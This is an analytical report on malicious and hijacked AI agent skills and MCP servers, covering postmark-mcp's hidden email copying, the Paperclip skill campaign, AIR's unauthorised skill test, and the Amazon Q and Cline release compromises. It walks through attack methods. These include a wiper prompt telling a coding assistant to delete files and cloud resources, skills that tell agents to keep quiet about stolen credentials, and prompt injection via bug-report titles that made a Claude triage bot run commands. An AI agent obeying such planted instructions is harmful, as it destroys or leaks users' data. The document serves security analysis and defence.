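The word "vulnerabilities" is misleading here because the publisher of a malicious skill adds the harmful feature on purpose. The reverse shell in the calculator, for example, was its payload. "Harmful features" would have been a better term, especially since the same group had recently used "vulnerability" for problems caused mostly by negligence.

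The total of 632 also counts repeated instances of the same technique within a skill. For example, Liu and colleagues recorded 159 instances of downloading and running outside code in only 118 skills. In their conclusion, they write that skills layer an average of 4.03 "techniques", which overstates the variety.

The argument still has some force, because a skill that finds a password, sends it away and tells the agent to keep quiet is hard to explain as the result of three separate mistakes. The number of problems in a skill is weaker evidence of intent on its own, because careless publishers make several mistakes too. In the earlier study, 44.2% of the flagged skills had problems in two or more categories, which Liu and colleagues attributed to carelessness, saying that insecure practices tend to cluster. In the next study, they interpreted a similar pattern as deliberate planning.

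One account, which Liu and colleagues call "smp_170", also had a large influence on the results. It published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) and accounted for 370 of the 632 harmful features. Its skills used the names of 85 brands in 15 industries and shared 26 identical lines. They included an assurance that users' credentials were never transmitted, but installed a program from an outside domain.

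Without this actor, the average falls from 4.03 to 3.64 features per skill, so the actor explains only part of the high count. But its 85 copies of one template are evidence of one publisher's intent, not of 85 independent decisions. A company that sells connections to many online services might also publish dozens of similar skills with a shared installer. The promise about credentials is stronger evidence, if the installer broke it.

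### Collecting credentials and sending data

Liu and colleagues argue that the combination of reading a password and sending data "signals intent", although either can be innocent on its own. They counted how often the 157 skills collected credentials from the computer's settings and how often the skills sent data to an outside address.

| | Sent data out | Did not send data out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
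| Collected credentials | 58 | 43 | 101 |
| Did not collect credentials | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Total | 79 | 78 | 157 |

The odds ratio, which compares the odds of sending data in the two rows, is:

(58 × 35) / (43 × 21) ≈ 2.2

Of the skills that collected credentials, 57% also sent data out, compared with 38% of the others, so transmission was about 1.5 times as likely. Liu and colleagues describe it as 2.2 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

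A statistical test gave p = 0.020. If the two techniques were unrelated, an association at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time. Researchers who test many pairs will find some such associations by luck, so Liu and colleagues say they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. They also say that there were 91 pairs of techniques and that this result survived the correction. With 91 comparisons, the threshold would be:

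0.05 / 91 ≈ 0.00055

A p-value of 0.020 is about 36 times too large to pass the correction for multiple comparisons. One of the 14 patterns never appeared in a malicious skill, so there may have been only 78 usable pairs, but the result would still fail. It would pass only with two comparisons or fewer. An appendix lists two formal hypotheses, with this one first, and Liu and colleagues may have had those in mind. But they also say they chose pairs that often occurred together and then tested them, which is the situation the correction is meant for.

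The test also wrongly treats the 157 skills as independent. At least 83 of the 101 skills that collected credentials came from smp_170, and at most two of the other 56 did. The comparison is therefore largely between one actor's template and everyone else's skills.

Even a very small p-value would not show that the combination indicates intent. The table includes only skills already classified as malicious, so it can only show how those skills differ from one another. Many legitimate skills also collect a key and send it, because programs log in to online services that way. Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key.

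Whether credential access is malicious depends on whose credentials the skill takes, where it sends them and whether the user agreed. The decoys could show directly where credentials went, and Liu and colleagues write that a skill flagged for harvesting credentials counted as malicious only if the sandbox showed credentials leaving. Their labels fit this rule poorly. They recorded some form of credential access in 107 skills but found that only 67 of those also sent data out. The other 40 may have qualified as malicious on other grounds, or a program they downloaded may have sent the data.

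### The candidates that stayed quiet

The 3.7% figure holds only if most of the unconfirmed candidates were harmless, and Liu and colleagues' findings suggest they were not. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that static analysis had flagged but the later stages had not confirmed. They classified 93.2% as having "dormant triggers", meaning code that had not activated within 60 seconds. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed because they needed more than one session.

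In the main text, Liu and colleagues say only that the first group contained dormant triggers, but in an appendix they call it "dormant malware". If 93.2% of the 4,130 candidates are malware, there are about 3,850 more malicious skills. With the 157 confirmed skills and the roughly 78 missed attacks included, about 95% of static alarms would be correct. If the dormant code is harmless, about 5.5% of the alarms are correct.

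A trigger can be excellent evidence of intent, because few legitimate tools need to wait until nobody is watching. One skill, "Stealth Ops", downloaded a second program only if it had full administrator rights, was on a computer that seemed to be in real use, and was running outside office hours.

But legitimate software also contains plenty of code that will not run during a one-minute test, for example because it needs a paid account, a particular operating system or a file that the sandbox lacks. The three groups in the sample review also have no obvious place for an ordinary skill that matched a pattern by accident. Such matches are common, and the dormant group probably includes some.

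The dismissed runtime alarms support the same conclusion. Most of those 605 skills were benign tools, so a 10% random sample of the unconfirmed candidates should have included at least 30 such tools. The reviewers found only about 20 legitimate security tools in the sample. This could be chance, or they may have classified some benign tools as dormant.

Liu and colleagues respond that the 157 are a lower bound and that they chose to miss some attacks to avoid false accusations. This is reasonable for a study that labels people's work as malicious. They also report 99.6% precision, meaning that almost every skill their method flags as malicious really is. However, they tested it on 150 skills they had already confirmed as malicious and 150 benign skills that had matched no warning pattern. The test left out the difficult cases in between and could not show whether the confirmed skills were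 labelled correctly.

### Removal by the registries

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries before publishing. The registries had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted the paper and later removed the other ten. Liu and colleagues regard this as independent confirmation, because registry operators can see user reports, download records and a publisher's history.

The removals show that the operators found the reports credible enough to act on. Like the GPT Store removals, they are weaker evidence of the publishers' intent, because a registry loses little by delisting a skill. The operators also started from the researchers' evidence, so their decisions were not fully independent. Liu and colleagues describe both registries as having no central vetting, so neither is likely to have investigated the publishers' motives in depth.

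Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one actor dominates the data and advise readers to interpret the overall statistics with that in mind. They also accept that labelling involves judgement when intent is unclear. They respond to the charge of circular reasoning by saying that the static patterns only narrowed the search and that the final labels came from observed behaviour. This answers the objection about static analysis, but it doesn't address the use of undocumented behaviour both to select malicious skills and to describe them.

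### Attempts to check the labels

Outside researchers have tried to reuse the 157 skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that only 57 could still be retrieved from their public repositories by March, and that the published scanning software detected six of those. The researchers describe that software as a set of rules followed by a language model, so their test may not have repeated the sandbox runs and certainly did not repeat the human review. The result suggests that the software cannot reproduce the labels without the reviewers, but it doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

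Yang and colleagues pose a more direct challenge. They obtained all 157 skills from Liu and colleagues and re-examined them, classifying each separately by intent and by harm. They called a skill malicious if its publisher designed it to compromise the user, and suspicious if they could not determine the intent. They called a skill with legitimate intent risky if it could cause harm and benign if it could not.

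They confirmed 95 of the 157 as malicious (61%), reclassified 34 as benign, and judged the other 28 risky or suspicious. By this standard, more than a third did not belong in a collection of confirmed malicious skills.

The disagreement may be concentrated among the less typical skills, the 72 that did not come from smp_170. The 85 skills from smp_170 were so similar that a reviewer would probably give them all the same label. That label would have to be "malicious", because only 62 skills received any other label. Yang and colleagues would then have confirmed just 10 of the other 72 as malicious.

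Yang and colleagues may not have been right in every case where the two groups differed. They don't report how often their reviewers agreed or mention having the sandbox logs. Their definition of malicious is also narrower, since it requires an intention to compromise the user, while Liu and colleagues include manipulation of the agent. A skill that overrides an agent's normal behaviour for a harmless purpose could therefore be malicious under Liu and colleagues' definition but benign under Yang and colleagues'.

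Automated scanners also had trouble with these skills. Yang and colleagues ran a Tencent scanner three times with the same settings on the 95 malicious and 34 benign skills, and its verdicts differed between runs for 64.3% of them.

If the reclassification is right, the registries removed 34 benign skills. Liu and colleagues limited the damage to anyone they had mislabelled by withholding publishers' names and repository addresses and giving the full samples only to researchers who applied for access. This also makes it harder for a publisher to discover and contest the accusation.

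## Postmark-mcp: an app that turned malicious after it was trusted

In September 2025, an update to postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, so even a careful reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

### One added line

Postmark delivers email, such as receipts and password resets, for other businesses. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that AI agents could send mail through Postmark. A developer with the username "phanpak" copied that code and uploaded it under the same name to npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm.

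Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version, 1.0.0, to September 15. Version 1.0.16 followed on September 17. Koi, which later audited ClawHub, found one new line in version 1.0.16 that added a hidden recipient to outgoing mail. The line was still in version 1.0.18, released the same day.

The code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published in full, copied only some emails, although Koi says the server copied every one. The server had one tool for ordinary messages and another for messages built from a template, and only the first added the hidden recipient. Businesses often use templates for password resets and receipts, so some of the most sensitive mail may not have been copied.

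Koi's monitoring system flagged the update, and its researchers contacted the publisher and reported the package to npm. The publisher did not reply but soon deleted the package, before npm did. Herkos' *The malicious server*, a summary by a small MCP security project, dates the deletion to September 25, eight days after the harmful release.

Deleting the package stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending mail to the hidden address. Nobody issued a patch, and Koi and Postmark told users to uninstall the server and replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it. Postmark now offers an official server on npm under ActiveCampaign's name.

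### How many people used it

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% of them represented organisations actively using the server, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day, and 300 × 50 = 15,000

Koi calls this a guess, and it is probably too high. The package was online for only about ten days, and The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. The version numbers allow for up to 19 releases, which would average about 86 downloads each. Some of those would come from the same people updating, and others from automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Dave Ferguson of the security company ReversingLabs noted that the official project on GitHub had only two stars and one person following its changes.

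Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* lists 15,000 users. This looks like a misprint for 1,500, because the article also reports the same 20% and 300 organisations, and 20% of 15,000 would be 3,000.

### Whether the publisher planned it

The published accounts disagree about whether the publisher planned the attack from the start. Postmark describes an impersonator who built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, also describes deliberate waiting. Koi's report supports both readings. It describes a three-phase attack that begins with building a legitimate tool, but it also raises the question of what made a developer with a real name and a respectable record betray his users. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) concludes that nobody is likely to ever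 know the motive. The publisher has not explained it and did not answer Infosecurity Magazine.

This publisher released all fifteen clean versions in about two days, whereas Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Few users could have come to rely on the server in that time, and the rapid releases look more like a developer fixing a new package than a patient attempt to win trust. A change of heart is also less likely after two days than after two years of honest maintenance, though still possible.

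The clean versions are poor evidence of whether the publisher planned the theft from the start, because a publisher who thought of it later would also have released harmless versions first.

The copied name is stronger evidence of a plan, but it is not conclusive. The package also listed its author as the Postmark employee who had created the original. Both names could have been copied with the code. The package's description said that it used Postmark's official software kit, not that Postmark had published it. An honest developer might also upload a project from GitHub to npm to make it easier to install.

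The publisher may also never have meant to steal anything. The hidden recipient's address began with "phan", like the publisher's username, and Koi thought its domain belonged to another of the publisher's projects. A thief would usually choose an address that is harder to trace. A developer testing the server might copy messages to himself and forget to remove the line of code. However, the line was still there two releases later, and an honest developer who heard about it from Koi would probably have published a corrected version and warned users. The publisher instead deleted the package without comment, while installed copies kept sending mail to the hidden address.

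An intruder probably did not take over the npm account, though outsiders have got code into releases of the coding assistants Amazon Q and Cline. An intruder would have little reason to send stolen mail to the account owner's own address, and an owner who had lost control of the account would probably have said so. On the day Koi published, Snyk did not know whether the official GitHub project had also been affected. Postmark later ruled out any problem with its own services.

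The publisher most likely added the line on purpose. Ferguson suggested that the attack may have been "just a test", which would fit the traceable address and the unpopular target. It is unclear whether the publisher decided on it before September 15 or on September 17.

### Why "from the outset" fails as a definition

The 2024 app store study described a malicious app as one that its maker designs to cause harm. If that means harm from the outset, whether postmark-mcp was malicious depends on when its publisher decided to copy users' mail, which nobody can establish. Version 1.0.0 was already malicious, though harmless, if the publisher had the idea before September 15, but if the idea came on September 17, the server was never malicious, even while it was copying people's mail.

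It makes more sense to judge each version separately, because the publisher's original intentions are unknown. The earlier versions were harmless, but versions 1.0.16 to 1.0.18 were malicious on the most plausible reading of the evidence.

Databases of malicious software already record the version in which a package became malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records that the package "turned malicious in v1.0.16", and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) starts from the same version. The Snyk entry lists no CVE number, unlike the records for EchoLeak, and Snyk advises users to avoid the malicious versions.

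ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, an automated report on version 1.0.18, lists four detections of malware that its analysts had confirmed, and also "No known vulnerabilities detected". The two results are compatible because the hidden recipient was not a flaw that an outsider could exploit. A company that checked its software only for known vulnerabilities would have approved the server.

Labeling each version separately does not settle whether to trust the publisher. Version 1.0.15 did not copy users' email, but anyone who kept it and accepted updates would have received version 1.0.16 from the same account. Snyk advised users to consider removing the publisher's 31 other npm packages in case one of them also turned malicious. That is a reasonable precaution, but it is not evidence that those packages were malicious.

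An app's clean record doesn't guarantee that its next release will be safe. After a 2026 attack on ordinary software packages, the SANS Internet Storm Center pointed out that a legitimate publisher account doesn't prove that a release is legitimate.

### Turning, waiting and changing hands

A trusted app can turn malicious because its publisher's intentions change, because the publisher planned it from the start and was waiting for users, or because somebody else acquires the app. Users may suffer the same harm in each case, but investigators need different evidence, and registries have different people to hold responsible.

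| | Did the original publisher mean harm at first? | Evidence that would help | Whom the registry should stop trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher turns | No | A long honest record before the change | The publisher, from the change onwards |
| The publisher waits | Yes | Preparations that began before the first clean release | The publisher, including for apps that still look clean |
| The app changes hands | Usually not | Records of a sale or a new account holder | The new owner |

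Postmark-mcp belongs in one of the first two rows, and nothing suggests that the package changed owners. A sale would be harder for users to notice than a takeover by an intruder, because the old owner cooperates and nobody warns them.

Control can also pass to someone else without a transfer of the app. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security examined web addresses that developers had used as placeholders and found that some now sent visitors to scams. The skills' publishers presumably meant no harm, and the skills' text may not have changed. Such a skill is closer to a vulnerable app than a malicious one, since its publisher relied on an address that somebody else controlled.

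### A publisher who waited

There is much better evidence that a July 2026 campaign was planned in advance. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account called "karli-paperclip". On July 2, whoever ran the account registered a misspelling of a web address for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and set up a look-alike GitHub organisation with a full copy of Paperclip's code.

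Paperclip's skills were part of that code. By July 5, the copies were listed on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel, and were still identical to the originals. The publisher added harmful code elsewhere in the project on July 6 and changed the skills' instructions on July 11. Agents that followed the new instructions ran a program that collected passwords and access keys. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

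The misspelled address is the best evidence that the publisher planned the attack. The publisher registered it three days before the first clean listing, then used it to deliver the malware and receive the stolen data. Someone who copies an open-source project for honest reasons has no use for an address that could be mistaken for the original's. No similar evidence has been found for postmark-mcp, where the receiving domain seems to have been an ordinary side project.

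"From the outset" would describe this publisher reasonably well, but it would not have helped a reviewer on July 5. The skills contained nothing harmful that day, but a reviewer who concluded that they were safe to keep would have been wrong. Between July 6 and July 10, the skills were clean but the project around them was not, so whether the app was malicious depended on what counted as the app.

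The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the campaign's success to patience. The harmful instructions came only six days after the first listing, though, and the publisher may have spent some of that time finishing the malware. The delay still seems to have helped. The skills lasted 22 days after they turned harmful. The same publisher also uploaded two infected packages to PyPI, and researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Closer monitoring of PyPI, rather than the skills' clean start, may explain some of that difference.

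Zenity Labs counted more than 1.7 million installations across the family of skills. It says that this is not a count of separate users and that it does not know how many people the malware affected. The total also includes installations from before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Zenity sells security products for agents, which is another reason to treat the figure with care.

### When the app stays the same

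The security company AIR went a step further in a test it described in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill that offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill got into a popular marketplace, and every scanner AIR tried rated it safe. Its setup instructions were on a website AIR controlled. After people installed the skill, AIR changed those instructions so that agents ran a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR.

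AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed either claim, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for vetted skills. The weakness exists however many agents were reached. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills which fetch outside content are risky, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

The harmful change to postmark-mcp came with a new version number, so users who had pinned their installation to version 1.0.15 would never have received the code that added the hidden recipient. Pinning would not have helped against AIR's skill, which took instructions from a website while its own files stayed the same. A verdict on such an app therefore applies to a particular version at a particular time.

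Pinning the version can fail for other reasons. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in four leading coding agents that let an attacker replace a plugin even when the user had pinned it to a reviewed version.

Registries can respond by checking apps repeatedly. Suppose a registry scans every app once every T days, and each scan has a probability p of catching a harmful change. If the change is equally likely to happen at any time between two scans, the average delay before the registry catches it is:

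average delay = T/2 + T × (1 − p)/p

The first part is the average wait for the next scan, and the second is the delay added by scans that miss. With weekly scans and p = 0.5, the delay averages 3.5 + 7 = 10.5 days. Daily scans would reduce it to 1.5 days. The formula underestimates the delay because it assumes scans are independent, and a scanner that misses something once will often miss it again.

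For AIR's skill, p was close to zero. The scanners examined only the files in the package, so scanning every hour would have made no difference. A registry would have to check the outside instructions as well, or refuse skills that depend on them. Refusing them would be safer but would also exclude honest publishers who keep their documentation online so they can update it.

### Classifying AIR's skill

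AIR's skill is hard to classify because AIR clearly meant to deceive people but apparently not to hurt them. The skill led users to believe they were getting setup instructions for a Google product, and it collected their email addresses without telling them. A study that looked for undocumented behaviour would have counted the skill as malicious, and the evidence available at the time would have justified that.

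Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's text and concluded that a publisher who meant no harm could have used the same wording. The text therefore could not show whether AIR was honest, and the skill's behaviour after the change was also consistent with a thief starting small. The best evidence of AIR's purpose is that the script took little when it could have taken much more, and that AIR itself published an account of the test. A publisher who calls an app "research" only after someone else has exposed it is much less credible.

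AIR's test was well intended but did some harm. Unlike a penetration tester, AIR had no permission from its users. Those users lost some privacy, and some companies may have had to investigate what the script had done. AIR also stood to gain commercially from showing that existing marketplaces were unsafe.

"Unauthorised research" is probably a fairer label than "malicious". A registry should still remove the skill, because users never agreed to take part in the research and somebody outside the registry can change what the skill does. The registry has less reason to treat AIR like the publisher of the Paperclip copies, though it could reasonably ban a company that tests users without their permission.

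Unlike the two demonstration apps in the app store study, AIR's skill stayed online after the test. Hoppe found it publicly available in September 2026, three months after AIR described it. Anyone who installed it would still have depended on AIR, or on whoever controls that web address next, to keep the instructions harmless.

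## Amazon Q and Cline: honest apps that shipped an attacker's code

Outsiders got their own code into official releases of two coding assistants, Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 and Cline in February 2026. Both are agents that write and run code on a programmer's computer. Unlike the publisher of postmark-mcp, neither publisher wrote the harmful code, but users still received it from the usual source under the usual name.

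The two attacks followed similar steps. In each, the outsider got in through a flaw in the system for building and publishing the app, and did not need a flaw in the app itself.

| | Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0 | Cline 2.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | An automated build exposed an access token with too many permissions | An AI helper that sorted bug reports would run commands for strangers |
| Takeover | The intruder used the token to change the source code | Someone used a stolen token to publish a release |
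| Harmful feature | A prompt to delete files and cloud resources | A line that installed another agent, OpenClaw |
| Harm to users | None known, because the code contained an error | An unwanted program on their computers |

### A wiping command in Amazon Q

Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps the code for its Visual Studio Code extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, ran proposed changes automatically. While it ran them, its memory held a token for the repository, a secret that works like a password. A proposed change could contain code that extracted the token, as AWS (2025) explained in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*.

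The token let the intruder change the extension's code, as AWS acknowledged in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Read access alone would have been nearly worthless, since the code was public. The intruder added a malicious file or passage to the repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the intruder proposed the change on July 13 and that Amazon released it on July 17. Fortune (2025) reports that the release passed Amazon's verification and stayed public for two days. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that total covers every version, so it doesn't show how many people received this one.

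The injected prompt instructed the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" by deleting the user's files and settings, using AWS's command-line tools to delete the user's cloud resources, and continuing until it had finished. News reports called this a prompt injection, but the instruction was part of the app, so it would have reached the assistant from its own publisher's software rather than from outside content such as the email used in EchoLeak.

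AWS said that the code was "unsuccessful in executing" because of a syntax error, which is slightly misleading because the takeover succeeded and only the last step failed. According to the CVE record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code ran when a user started the extension, but the error stopped it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line program. The security company Wiz also says, in *CodeBreach*, that the code ran on users' machines.

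AWS's assurance that no customer lost data is easier to check than Microsoft's about EchoLeak, because the faulty code was on users' own computers and AWS published a digital fingerprint of the version that contained it.

### Whether the intruder meant it to fail

The intruder contacted 404 Media, which broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The intruder said the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and that the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a test of whether Amazon would publicly admit to poor security.

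Someone whose real attack had failed could make the same claim afterwards, but two things give it some support. An intruder who can change an official release could delete files with ordinary code instead of relying on an AI assistant to obey a prompt. Going to the press also makes more sense for someone who wants publicity than for someone who wants to try again.

On the other hand, a harmless message would have made the same point. The intruder instead sent many strangers a detailed instruction to destroy their work and relied on one error to keep it from running. Even if the error was deliberate, that was reckless. AWS had to respond the same way whatever the motive.

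### How a bug report could lead to a Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with 5 million installations, according to its publisher. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer bug reports filed on GitHub. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how anyone with a GitHub account could take control of this Claude instance by writing instructions in a report's title. The title went straight into the prompt, and Claude had permission to run commands. When Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the injected instruction every time.

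The helper shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that built Cline's nightly test versions. That job had access to the tokens Cline used to publish its software, which the helper could not access directly. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to use them, and then steal the tokens from that job. The tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the registries did not have separate permissions for publishing test versions and finished ones.

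Someone who inspected every line of the Cline app would have missed all of this, because the prompt injection worked on a different agent that users never installed or saw.

Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to get a response, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the helper the same day.

By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. Khan found that several nightly builds had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that suggested planted cache files. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, identifies a GitHub account called "glthub-actions" and concludes that its owner had found Khan's test material before he was ready to publish. If that is right, the attacker learned of the flaw while Khan's report was still private, so his decision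 to go public did not start the attack.

On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working publication tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its tokens and checked every release since December, and that users did not need to do anything.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The failed builds and the email make the bug-report helper the most likely route, but that evidence is circumstantial.

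### Eight hours of version 2.3.0

The intruder's only change from the previous release was an added line that installed OpenClaw along with Cline, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected, so most of the 5 million installations were never at risk from this release.

Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads before Cline marked the version as deprecated roughly eight hours later. Automated systems probably made some of these downloads, and the number of people affected is unknown. But Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the added line did work on real computers.

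StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, only 14 minutes after publication. The version stayed up without a warning for 484 minutes in total. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, the number before the alarm was:

4,000 × 14 / 484 ≈ 116

Nearly all the downloads came after somebody had noticed the problem. A registry that suspended new versions after a credible warning could have prevented most of those downloads. It would sometimes suspend a harmless release, but a few hours' delay harms an honest publisher much less than a ban does.

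### A malicious version from an honest publisher

In its *Postmortem* (2026), Cline wrote that "no malicious code was delivered", because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The public database OSV carries Cline's advisory, with a severity of "low". It also has another entry for the same version, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), titled "Malicious code in cline".

Both descriptions are defensible. OpenClaw steals nothing by itself, and many people install it on purpose. But it is a powerful agent, and here an unauthorized release installed it on computers whose owners had not asked for it. The intruder could just as easily have added a password stealer. It is unclear why they chose OpenClaw, though it may have been a demonstration or a joke.

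Amazon Q 1.84.0 is easier to classify, because an instruction to wipe a user's computer is malicious whether or not it works. A scanner would have been right to block that version. The instruction alone doesn't show that AWS was malicious, since it could have appeared in the release without AWS's consent.

The evidence that clears the two publishers comes mostly from outside the code. In AWS's case, an intruder claimed responsibility, and AWS had no reason to delete the cloud resources that its customers pay for. In Cline's case, the best evidence is the email of February 10, which shows that an outside researcher had heard about stolen tokens a week before the release. Cline is therefore unlikely to have invented an intruder after somebody found the harmful code.

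### Withdrawal, new credentials and a repaired process

As with the hijacked email assistant, the bad version has to be removed, but users can keep the product once the publisher regains control of it.

AWS removed version 1.84.0 from distribution and released 1.85.0. It also told users to remove existing copies, including those modified by other developers, even though the injected code could not work as intended. Cline published version 2.4.0 and deprecated 2.3.0. Deprecating a version on npm is a weaker step than removing it, because the version normally stays available with a warning.

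Installing the clean release of Cline did not undo the attack, because OpenClaw was a separate program that stayed on the computer until the user uninstalled it.

Withdrawing a bad version achieves very little if the stolen token stays active, because the intruder can publish another one. Cline made the mistake of leaving a stolen token active before any bad version had been published. It checked its past releases on February 11, but that could show only that the thief had not used the token yet.

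The process also needs repair, or the next intruder can steal the new tokens in the same way. Cline removed the bug-report helper and stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handled publishing tokens. After the February release, it also switched to having GitHub's build service prove its identity to npm each time, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal. This would not help if an attacker controlled the build job, so the earlier changes still matter.

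AWS's first repairs were incomplete. In August 2025, Wiz showed that a proposed change could still extract a token from the build of another AWS repository, which holds a widely used JavaScript toolkit. eSecurity Planet's *AWS Console Supply Chain Flaw Could Have Enabled GitHub Repo Hijacks* notes that this worked despite the protections AWS had added after the Amazon Q incident. A filter was supposed to admit only trusted accounts, but it could also admit a stranger whose longer account number contained a trusted one. Wiz reported the problem without taking the attack further.

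AWS (2026) says it then replaced credentials, strengthened its build processes and audited all its open-source repositories. It also searched the logs and found no sign that anyone else had used the technique. A review this broad would have been worthwhile in July, when AWS already knew that an intruder had taken tokens for two repositories.

### CVE records for injected code

The Amazon Q release has a CVE number, as EchoLeak does, although the record describes code that somebody added on purpose. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), in force during both incidents, allow a product that someone has modified to become malicious to count as a vulnerability, though "general purpose deliberately malicious code" must never count as one. The 2026 edition, which took effect on August 25, keeps both provisions.

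The two rules roughly match the distinction between malicious and compromised apps. A ClawHavoc skill was malware from the start and cannot have a CVE number, while Amazon Q was a legitimate product that an intruder altered. Postmark-mcp is harder to classify because its own publisher modified a harmless package. That fits the wording of the second rule, but the rule's examples include "supply chain compromises", so its drafters probably meant changes made by intruders.

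The word "may" means that whoever issues CVE numbers decides whether to assign one. Amazon issues numbers for its own products and chose to create a record. Cline's advisory lists no CVE number. Both choices comply with the rules, but a company that checks its software only against CVE records could have found the Amazon Q release and missed the Cline one.

RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025) reproduces the details of Amazon's record. The severity score is 5.1 out of 10, or "medium", based on a low impact on the integrity of data and no impact on its availability. Code that deleted people's files would have scored much higher, so the medium score reflects the error in the intruder's code, not how serious the takeover was.

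The record also leaves out the over-powerful token. This makes sense for users, who can delete version 1.84.0 but cannot repair AWS's build service. But a researcher who counted CVE records to compare how carefully companies write their software would, in this case, be counting something other than careless coding.

CVE numbers are assigned just as unevenly elsewhere. An essay on longform.social describes Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected hundreds of npm packages from September 2025. Some infected versions received CVE numbers, but most did not. The essay complains that the CVE catalogue has begun "tracking incidents rather than defects in code". That description is fair, but users of an altered product still need a way to find out which copies to remove, and many companies already check for CVE records.

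CIRCL's vulnerability database lists 555 records in the category "embedded malicious code". One from October 2026 concerns Rank Math SEO PRO, an ordinary website plugin. Malware was present only in some of the copies of version 3.0.123 that people downloaded during a period of about eleven hours. Even a label attached to a version number can therefore be too broad, and it is safer to attach it to a fingerprint of the file.

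### The publisher's share of the blame

A publisher that falls victim to an attacker is still responsible for the security lapses that let the attacker in. The compromised app's users are victims too, and they had no control over how the publisher protected its tokens.

The case for negligence is stronger against Cline than it was against Microsoft over EchoLeak. Microsoft had to find and close several routes in a complicated product, whereas Cline could have removed most of the danger by switching off an optional helper. It went 39 days without doing so, then did it within a day once Khan published. Cline then told Khan that it had revoked all its old tokens, but one still worked, even though he had passed on the anonymous email that warned of this. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable" and admitted that it should have investigated the warning more carefully.

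None of this suggests that Cline wanted the attack. It published a clean version eight hours after the bad one and explained its mistake to Khan. A registry had little reason to ban Cline, but users could reasonably have turned off automatic updates, as Khan advised, until Cline showed that it controlled its releases again.

AWS was at fault mainly for how it set up the build. Restricting a token's permissions usually takes little work, and after the incident AWS strongly advised customers against automatically building changes from strangers. A spokesperson told SC Media that the intruder had exploited "a known issue". If AWS knew about it before July 13, its failure to restrict the token is hard to excuse, but the spokesperson may only have meant that AWS knew by the time of the statement.

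AWS was also slow to admit that it had distributed malicious code. On July 23, it said that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification". It confirmed the distribution two days later in an updated bulletin. The journalist Kevin McLaughlin wrote that if the intruder was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS "failed the test". That seems a little harsh given the correction, but the first statement would have led a customer to think that the intruder had been stopped before the release.

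### TrojanPony: impostors and a hijacked developer

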